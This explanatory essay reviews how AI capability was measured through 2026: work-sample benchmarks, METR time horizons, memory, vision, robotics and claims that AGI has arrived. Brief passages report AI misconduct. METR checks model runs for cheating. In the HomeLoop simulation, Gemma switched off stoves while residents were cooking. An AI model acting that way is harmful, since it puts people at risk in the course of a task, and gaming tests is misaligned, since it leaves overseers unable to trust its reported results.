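Some of the increase came from better test conditions. At first, agents had an hour for each project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the organizers had made major improvements, including longer time limits, so better models probably account for much of the later rise.

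The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent, while people gave it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges are often bad at using the software for viewing such files.

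### Why one model can score 71 percent and 2.5 percent

GPT-5.2 matched or beat the expert on 71 percent of GDPval tasks but passed only 2.5 percent of RLI projects, though it ran at a lower reasoning setting on RLI. Brand and Burnham compare the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, whose tasks come with many irrelevant files.

| Benchmark | Typical work | Average human time | Top score, February 2026 |
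|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Research, writing and spreadsheets in 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Design, video, audio and 3D modeling | 29 hours | 4% |

The Center for AI Safety found that success on RLI did not fall as projects got longer, so the length of the projects probably doesn't explain the low scores. Within GDPval, however, models did do worse on longer tasks. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three and was still much harder for models than GDPval, partly because its designers had revised the tasks to make them difficult for AI.

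The kind of work is a better explanation. GDPval mostly requires documents, which models handle well, while RLI mostly requires visual or audio products. RLI's organizers also excluded some work that suits models better, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a web browser.

Suppose a model succeeds at 75 percent of document tasks and 5 percent of multimedia projects. It would score 68 percent on a benchmark with nine document tasks for every multimedia project, and 12 percent if the proportions were reversed. Neither score would be the share of the economy's work that the model can do.

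GDPval and RLI graders also apply different standards. A GDPval grader chooses between two pieces of work, so a model can win with a better-organized report, while an RLI evaluator decides whether a client would accept the work as finished. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how either group makes these decisions in practice, or how much weight they give to superficial qualities.

### METR's time horizon

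METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The length is in human working time, and AI agents usually finish several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

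1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives each task's length. For some tasks, experts estimate the length instead.
2. The model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the results for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

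The curve is much like the one that Zhou and colleagues fit to their demand ratings:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(ln t − ln h)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the horizon and k is how steeply success falls. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks of each of four lengths.

| Task length | Tasks solved (of 20) | Share solved | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 19 | 95% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 15 | 75% | 79% |
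| 4 hours | 11 | 55% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 20% | 21% |

The best fit has k ≈ 0.95 and h ≈ 4.1 hours, so the model's time horizon is about 4.1 hours. The same curve crosses 80 percent at about 58 minutes, so someone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can give it only much shorter tasks.

In the table below, the results for the first four models come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The Claude Opus 4.6 result comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the GPT-6 Astra result comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

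| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved nearly all of METR's tasks. With so few failures, METR can't estimate precisely the task length at which the model's success rate falls to half. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. In May 2026, it warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

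METR added longer tasks for its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original study. In January, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a work week. Progress has been near the fast end of what she expected.

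METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a definite test of success, so a horizon of a week does not mean that a model can do any job for a week. The people who set the times were new to each task, and someone already familiar with the project might have needed much less time. According to Faisal, no model met the standard in METR's update on work that requires judgment rather than a checkable answer.

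The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The measure also assumes longer tasks are harder for AI. This is true of METR's software tasks but not of RLI projects, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate a time horizon for those projects.

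### Computer use and OpenAI's own agents

Much office work requires moving between programs that people operate with a mouse and keyboard. Computer-use benchmarks test whether an agent can do the same by looking at the screen. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 72.6 percent on one of these benchmarks, OSWorld 2.0, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7 percent and taken about 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, a test of office automation, Astra scored 41.4 percent and Sol scored 18.1 percent.

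The OSWorld figure includes partial credit, so it doesn't mean that Astra finished 73 percent of the tasks. The gap between a partial-credit score and the share of tasks fully completed can be large. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 professional tasks from 55 sub-industries, Astra scored 73.1 percent with partial credit but fully passed only 42.6 percent of the tasks. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully passed 45.9 percent.

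OpenAI has also measured how well its agents do its own researchers' work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated how often the agents succeeded at research tasks that people gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. In October the agents completed 46 percent of these tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success also varied by type of work, with a rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing code that serves models (runs them for use).

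These figures suggest that an agent's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of task. Astra succeeds half the time on METR tasks of about 40 hours, while agents at OpenAI succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours. This may be because OpenAI's tasks came from its own research, where an agent may need to know how a large body of code fits together or what a colleague decided last month.

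OpenAI's sample has its own bias, because its researchers choose which tasks to give to agents. They may do the tasks they expect agents to fail themselves, which would raise the success rate. They may also delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the progress.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on a smaller scale. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

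### What work samples leave out

GDPval's instructions give the model everything it needs to know, while people at work often have to find out what their task is. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. A person who lacked such details would often ask a colleague. HiL-Bench, a separate benchmark from Scale Labs, tests whether agents notice that information is missing and ask for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 65 percent on it.

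GDPval also excludes tasks that require communication between people, and RLI excludes tutoring, project management and any other project that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that AI systems with near-perfect scores would change these jobs without fully automating them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking.

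Someone also has to take responsibility when the work is wrong. Experts reviewed the GDPval tasks that GPT-5 lost and rated about 3 percent of the failures catastrophic, meaning dangerously wrong or harmful, such as a wrong diagnosis. GPT-5 lost about 61 percent of the time, so roughly 2 percent of all its work was catastrophic (0.61 × 0.03 ≈ 0.02). The experts reviewed only GPT-5's work, so there is no human rate for comparison. The estimate of time saved does not account for the harm such mistakes cause, and in medicine or law one of them could outweigh the time saved on hundreds of good results.

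None of these tests includes physical work. They can cover a nurse's paperwork but not lifting a patient. So even a perfect score on all of them would not show that a system meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, unless "most economically valuable work" means most work at a computer.

### What work samples add to tests of faculties

Psychological test batteries are designed to measure one ability at a time, but a job usually requires several at once. A person or model can sometimes do the job without an ability that seems necessary. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, yet graders preferred its work to an experienced professional's on 39 percent of GDPval tasks. Lacking an ability may not matter for a task that takes a day, even if it would be disabling over months of work.

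Work samples can also test for quality that is hard to define in advance. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading projects with detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They switched to asking whether a client would accept the project as a whole.

The disadvantage is that a failed project doesn't show which ability was missing. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures in architecture, games and websites to agents' inability to check their work by looking at it or trying it out. GDPval suggests that not looking is only part of the problem. GPT-5 initially inspected images of its own work in only 15 percent of cases. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check, it did so in 97 percent, but the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell only from 86 to 64 percent. GPT-5 still missed or failed to fix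 most of the errors when it looked.

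## Lasting memory, visual perception and physical skill

Memory, vision and physical skill are the abilities people most often say AI lacks. Much of the evidence they cite, such as GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage, dates from 2025. Models have since improved greatly at vision and somewhat at learning from experience, but robots still fail at many household tasks, even in simulation.

### Where a model keeps information

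Information that a model uses can be in four places.

| Place | What it holds | After the session ends |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the adjustable connections) | What the model learned in training | Stay the same |
| Context window | The text and images the model is processing now | Empty |
| Compacted summary | A shorter version of earlier context | Lost unless the software saves it |
| External notes | Files or a database outside the model | Remain, but the software must load them again |

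Suppose a user mentions on Monday that she is allergic to peanuts. The sentence enters the context window, and the model uses it when suggesting recipes, but its weights don't change. When she starts a new session on Tuesday, the window is empty, so the model has no access to this information unless the software saved a note and loads it. Even within one session, compaction can lose the fact if the summary leaves out the allergy.

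*IFCMemoryBench* (2026) divides an agent's long-term memory into facts, particular past events, and skills or routines. In its test, which is about buildings, an agent may have to answer a question using a correction that someone made to the room schedule in an earlier session.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether agents avoid relying on facts that later conversations have replaced. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests whether they act on the latest information. For example, an agent may be able to recite a customer's old and new addresses but still send her parcel to the old address.

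### Continual learning and catastrophic forgetting

Continual learning means improving over time by gaining and applying knowledge from experience while keeping useful earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses one step of it as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ is the model's weights, s is whatever the software keeps outside them, e is the new experience and U is the procedure that updates both. In most current agents θ stays fixed and only s changes.

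Developers don't keep training a model while it is in use, partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which later learning causes a large loss of earlier abilities. Researchers described the problem in 1989. It happens because a network uses the same weights for many things.

Suppose a network has two weights and calculates w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. With both weights at 1, it correctly answers 2 to the input (1, 1). A developer then trains it to answer 0 to the input (1, 0). It initially answers 1, so training lowers w₁ to 0. Training does not change w₂, because w₂ had no effect on this answer. The network then gets the new question right, but its answer to the old one has fallen from 2 to 1. Weights of 0 and 2 would have answered both correctly, but training on the new question alone could not produce them.

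Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, would lead this network to the right weights. Other remedies limit changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, or add new weights for each new task.

People forget too, but learning Spanish doesn't usually make someone unable to do arithmetic. One reason may be inhibition aimed at particular dendrites, the branches through which a nerve cell receives signals. A modeling study described in The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) suggests that this inhibition may let overlapping groups of cells store new memories without erasing old ones.

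### Tests of learning on the job

To separate learning from existing skill, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, run each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once starting fresh on every task. They calculate

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25 percent.

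One of the six sets of tasks has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so the agent has to unlearn some of what it knows.

| Model | How it kept its experience | Gain |
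|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history in the context window | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model maintains | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history in the context window | 20.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model maintains | 7.8% |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It did work better than the notepads and the playbook, but for GPT-5.4, Mem0 did just as well. Agents often stuck with an early mistake despite feedback that their answers were wrong. The results are from June 2026, when the models were already a few months old.

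*Continual Learning Exam*, from October, has 120 tasks, each with five levels, from 89 professional roles. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and can reuse what it learned in earlier ones. In one task, a chip team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent identifies which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, measures one bug, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks their security, and then writes a list of known faults for customers.

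The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code software, passed 42.2 percent of the levels with one submission. With feedback and a second try, it passed 47.7 percent and completed all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks.

These numbers make performance look worse than it is, because a level has about 27 requirements on average and missing any one of them means failing the level. An agent that met each requirement 98 percent of the time would pass only about 58 percent of levels (0.98²⁷), if its errors were independent. Opus 5 passed the first level of 86 percent of tasks. For levels two through five, it passed 66, 69, 85 and 70 percent of the time when it had passed the level before. Its pass rate did not fall steadily as the work built up, although the tasks in which it reached later levels may have been the ones that suited it best.

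The exam also doesn't isolate learning, since a skilled agent could pass many levels without remembering much. Isolating it would take a second run that resets the agent's saved knowledge before each task. The main results include no human participants, so they don't show whether Opus 5 learns less on the job than a new employee would.

The software used to run the models affects the results. The same six models passed an average of 28 percent of levels with an agent harness called Hermes-Agent and 17 percent with another called OpenClaw.

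### Whether notes are enough

Some people think notes and long context windows make it unnecessary to change a model's weights. Models with fixed weights can already do a lot this way. GPT-6 Astra completes about half of METR's week-long software tasks, and just keeping its reasoning from one turn to the next raised its scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Users can also read, correct or delete notes, or give them to a newer model. If a company trained one customer's information into weights shared by all its customers, the model might reveal it to someone else.

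The opposing view is that real expertise has to be stored in the model's weights. An employee who takes in 5,000 words an hour for 2,000 hours a year reaches 10 million words, ten times what fits in a million-word context window. The rest would have to go into summaries or files. An agent then has to identify a file as relevant before opening it, whereas an experienced doctor recognizes a rash without deciding to look it up.

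The results of Asawa and colleagues partly support both sides. Models improved with experience even though their weights never changed. But they usually improved less when they had to condense that experience into notes, as they would have to over a whole career.

Some direct evidence also supports storing memories as learned numbers instead of text. *RPMem* (2026) describes a memory of this kind that carries over between sessions. On questions about users' preferences, it raised the accuracy of five language models by 6 to 20 percentage points compared with giving them no history or the full history, whichever worked better. Remembering preferences is much easier than becoming an expert, though. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another method for retaining knowledge during continual learning.

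Asawa and colleagues tested no system that updates its weights, so their benchmark cannot settle the dispute. The case for weight updates seems stronger for jobs that take years to learn, but it still rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Researchers could settle the dispute by giving the same model months of work in one job, once with notes and once with weight updates.

### Vision tests that children pass

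*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 picture questions that need little language or knowledge, such as which shadow matches an object or where a line in a tangle ends. In January 2026, adults scored 94.1 percent and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 percent. In a smaller pilot study, the same model scored about 20 points below six-year-olds. *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar gap that month on another set of simple visual tasks, where children aged six and seven scored 95.3 and GPT-5 scored 67.3.

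The gap on BabyVision has since narrowed sharply for models that can use tools. *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot's Hugging Face page about its model, lists a score of 85.7 for Kimi K3 and 81.2 to 90.5 for four rivals. These models could run Python code, which lets a model enlarge part of a picture or follow a line pixel by pixel. The models in January had no tools, so some of the increase comes from the code. Allowing code isn't obviously unfair, since people solving such puzzles often trace the line with a pencil.

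Much of the difficulty seems to come from extracting fine detail from the image. *ResVision* (2026) tests a method that resizes pictures more carefully and lets a model inspect parts of them while keeping the whole image available. The scores are averages for four models.

| BabyVision questions | Model alone | With ResVision |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern recognition | 64% | 90% |
| Telling fine details apart | 42% | 78% |
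| Spatial perception | 40% | 68% |
| Visual tracking | 40% | 51% |

Tracking improved least. Following one line through many crossings takes many correct steps in a row, and a single switch to another line makes the answer wrong even if the whole picture is sharp.

### Recognition and spatial reasoning

The broadest recent comparison, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-6 Astra and five other models on 55 vision benchmarks in September. The human scores come from the original benchmarks, so the participants and conditions vary from one benchmark to another.

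| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Understanding video | 74.3 | 82.6 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Recognizing what is in an image | 77.0 | 98.9 |
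| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

The general claim that AI cannot see or reason about space is therefore out of date. But Astra was still well behind people at counting and recognition, which most adults find easier than the mathematics. The gap in pathology is less relevant to ordinary human vision, because few adults can identify types of cell nuclei.

In September, Astra was the only leading model close to human-level spatial reasoning. The next-best model scored 77.2 in three-dimensional reasoning.

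Models can also produce images that look right but contain errors. When Rasheed and colleagues asked Astra, working with an image generator, to brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley, the result had five pins instead of the original four.

*Sophon* (2026) uses simple geometric questions without the familiar objects and scenes that might give a model clues. People scored 84 to 94 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored 77 to 83 percent, and four open-weight models scored about 50 percent, no better than chance. The researchers could still read the right answer from the open models' internal activity more than 80 percent of the time. The models also did far better when given the points as written coordinates, and a little extra training raised open models to the level of the leading ones. The open models had apparently taken in the spatial information but failed to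 use it in their answers.

### Long video

An AI system can answer most of the questions in some video tests from a few dozen still frames. In *Video-Index* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 81 percent on Video-MME, a popular benchmark, when given 32 frames of each video, and 85 percent when given 600. On a harder second version of the benchmark, the same increase in frames raised its score from 46 to 60 percent.

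*DramaVQA* (2026) tests models on questions about television dramas. Models did reasonably well on clips averaging 7.6 minutes and significantly worse at 43 minutes. They did little better than random guessing on material averaging 9.3 hours and on complete series averaging 38.9 hours.

A model that took 600 frames from a 38.9-hour series would see one about every four minutes and could easily miss the relevant scene. It would do better to watch in sections and keep an organized record of what happened. Understanding long video is therefore partly a memory problem, which people who follow a series for months solve without taking notes.

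### Robots in unfamiliar settings

The robot results below come from simulations, which are cheaper and safer than tests in real homes but leave out many of the complications found there. Success rates in a real, unfamiliar kitchen could be much lower.

In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots in situations it had not practiced. The researchers tested it after each of three rounds of experience.

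| Type of task | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop tasks (LIBERO) | 88% | 92% |
| Tasks for two-armed robots (RoboTwin) | 78% | 90% |
| Single kitchen skills (RoboCasa365) | 28% | 48% |
| Kitchen tasks that combine skills (RoboCasa365) | 5% | 15% |

The last result comes from 40 attempts at eight tasks. Astra reached 44 percent on 16 other combined kitchen tasks, all new to the system, so the result depends heavily on which tasks researchers choose.

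*EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 71.3 percent on new combinations of kitchen skills, compared with 40.1 percent for the best earlier method in the study. The weights of the model that moved the robot stayed fixed, and the improvement came from the software around that model. This is some evidence that systems can improve at physical tasks without retraining the model that controls them.

Success also varies widely between tasks that people would find about equally easy. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested control programs on arrangements of objects held back for testing. After a round of improvement, the programs poured liquid into a cup every time, stacked bowls in 86 percent of trials, folded clothes correctly in 59 percent and inserted a key in 18 percent. They never put away a laptop and headphones successfully.

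A robot that works in one home may fail in another. In *HomeLoop* (2026), Google's open-weight model Gemma directed a simulated household robot and connected devices such as smoke alarms. Its results in the main test house suggested it would succeed at 105 of 174 tasks in ten other homes, but it succeeded at 73, or 42 percent. In seven of the eight homes with a cooking task, Gemma switched off the stove while a resident was using it, which it had not done in the main house.

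### Whether cognition includes the body

A robot's trouble with keys does not affect the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which leaves out motor skill, but it could lower a system's score a lot on the measure in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, which gives sensory and motor ability half the weight.

The best argument for leaving physical skill out of a measure of cognition is that paralyzed people can think as well as anyone else. The argument for including it is that moving well also requires prediction and decision-making. Someone carrying a full cup through a crowded room has to predict where people will step and how the liquid will move, and decide when to slow down. A person with a broken arm can still make these predictions and decisions.

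Researchers can partly separate the limits of a robot's body from those of the model controlling it by testing whether the same robot can do the task under different control. In *HomeLoop*, a scripted program had completed all 174 tasks with the same robot, so the robot's body was not the obstacle when Gemma failed. Turning off someone's stove while they cook is a failure of judgment, and should count even under a definition of cognition that excludes motor skill. A person operating the robot remotely would also provide a human baseline. If the person inserted the key 95 percent of the time and the model 18 percent, closing the gap would not require better hardware.

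When assessing which human abilities AI has, it makes sense to report physical skill separately. Including it in a total score would hide how well a system reasons, and omitting it would leave out abilities that nearly all adults have.

### How much text a child and a model need

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a 13-year-old has encountered about 100 million words. The paper describes the difference as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures imply about five. At three quarters of a word per token, Llama 3 processed roughly 110,000 times as many words as the child.

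The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition that began in 2023, is meant to narrow this gap. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes its two main tracks, which limit training to 10 million and 100 million words.

*Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on small amounts of text, transcribed from what individual children aged 6 to 36 months heard and said. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar but less at meaning and knowledge of the world. Transcripts leave out experiences such as touching a radiator, from which a child can learn what "hot" means.

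Children also become better at learning words as they grow. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates how often a child hears a word before learning it:

exposures = words heard per month × age in months when learned × frequency of the word

A child who hears 600,000 words a month and learns a word at 20 months has heard it about 240 times by then, if it makes up one in every 50,000 words. Children learned faster over time, but the language models did not. The researchers trained these models from scratch on at most 24 million words, and the main one had only 124 million parameters, so the result may not apply to leading models.

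Comparing word counts is unfair to models in several ways. Children also learn by seeing, touching and asking questions. Llama 3 learned far more than a 13-year-old knows, including law, medicine and programming. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a child's brain, while a model's weights start out random.

However, evolution can't account for everything a child knows. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The text that Llama 3 processed takes up roughly 60 terabytes, about 80,000 times as much. Evolution also couldn't have supplied English vocabulary, since a baby adopted into a Japanese-speaking family learns Japanese just as easily. But it could supply a good way of learning and some useful expectations, such as that objects persist.

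The comparison is fair as a measure of how much text it takes to produce a competent speaker, and children need far less. But it is misleading as a comparison of learning methods, because the child starts with an evolved brain. Pre-training may be more like evolution and childhood combined, in which case it is better to compare how quickly a trained model and an adult learn something new. Astra needed fewer actions than people in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in longer professional work the best systems that Asawa and colleagues tested achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible from experience.

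## The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

Some researchers and executives believe that AI already has human-level intelligence, despite its gaps in memory, vision and physical skill. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, writing that "the evidence is clear." The four are professors at the University of California San Diego, in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science.

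### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues begin by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This requires breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They set no exact threshold, because any threshold would be arbitrary, and instead rely on clear cases, such as people having general intelligence and pocket calculators lacking it.

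Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, lists four things that general intelligence does not require in the professors' view:

- Perfection, since even experts make mistakes in their own fields.
- Universal mastery, since nobody can do every cognitive task.
- Human likeness, since the brain is only one possible design for a mind.
- Superintelligence, since people are generally intelligent without it.

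The rest of the argument has four steps:

1. We can't look inside other people's heads, so we infer their intelligence from how they talk, act and solve problems.
2. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates, and we should judge machines in the same way.
3. Leading language models perform well on increasingly demanding kinds of evidence.
4. The best explanation is that they have general intelligence, as it would be for a person.

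For the third step, Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Met by February 2026, in their view? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | No, but few people meet it either |

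The proofs of famous conjectures in autumn 2026 arguably belong in the third tier, so the evidence is stronger now than when they wrote.

### The Turing test result

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, also at UC San Diego, ran such a test and published the results in March 2025 as *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. One group of participants was made up of students, and the other of paid online workers.

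Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent. But Jones and Bergen had told the model to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without this persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 36 percent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 21 percent.

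GPT-4o could write computer programs and answer university exam questions, while ELIZA mostly turned people's statements back into questions. A test on which the two score about the same measures whether a few minutes of chat seem human, not how much a system can do. Chen and colleagues are right to put this kind of evidence in the lowest tier, and their argument would hold without it.

### An earlier version

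Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford University, claimed in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here. They compared the chatbots of the time to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that people now recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer despite its many limitations. According to Musser's summary, their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

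Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system much broader abilities. A user can describe almost any task in words, and a model can use words or code to call other programs for tasks it does poorly. But some abilities are much harder to reach through language than others. For example, robots directed by the best language models still fail at many kitchen tasks that people find easy.

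In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted a system as AGI because of its breadth, even if it did many things badly, whereas Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, also require depth. On the "Levels of AGI" grid, the first claim fits the Emerging row, which already included ChatGPT in 2023, and the second is closer to the Competent row.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later look back on Astra as the start of AGI, and emphasized its ability to operate a computer. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

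Both men have a financial interest in the claim. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. Huang had already announced AGI's arrival once that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

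A week after the release, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society, which represents researchers in the field, therefore compared Astra with tests that others had proposed over the years. Besides the Turing test, they include:

- the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it
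- the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home
- the Robot Student Test, in which a machine has to earn a university degree
- the Employment Test, in which a system has to do the jobs that people are paid for

Nobody had tried Astra on many of these tests. For the Turing and Lovelace tests, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's results in simulated kitchens suggest that it would often fail the Coffee Test, and its work samples show that it could do only part of what the Employment Test requires.

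The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Shortly after Brockman's remarks, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had only put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI usually means a single system, and a company whose models can together do almost everything may not have one model that can.

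### The ten Marcus-Brundage tasks

After Huang's announcement, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks he had agreed on two years earlier with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes their bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Both agreed that doing so would be strong evidence of generality. Developers may adapt a system to each task at reasonable cost, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The list leaves out physical tasks so that the result would not depend on advances in robot hardware.

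Marcus will donate $2,000 if AI succeeds, and Brundage will donate $20,000 if it doesn't. These odds are fair to Brundage only if the chance of success is at least 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance of winning.

A panel of judges will decide the result. The deadline is more than a year away, so for now the status of each task depends on indirect evidence.

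| Task | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and explain the plot twist | Doubtful. Models did much worse on 43 minutes of television drama than on 8. |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies | Likely. A whole novel fits in a large context window. |
| Write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unclear. Models still invent facts, though they can look things up. |
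| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Likely for turn-based games, given the ARC-AGI-3 results. Less clear for fast ones. |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unclear, for the same reason as biographies. |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Unclear. Astra completes about half of METR's week-long software tasks, which is not "reliably". |
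| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | Not shown. |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | Not shown. |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Arguably done in mathematics, if the judges count it as science. |
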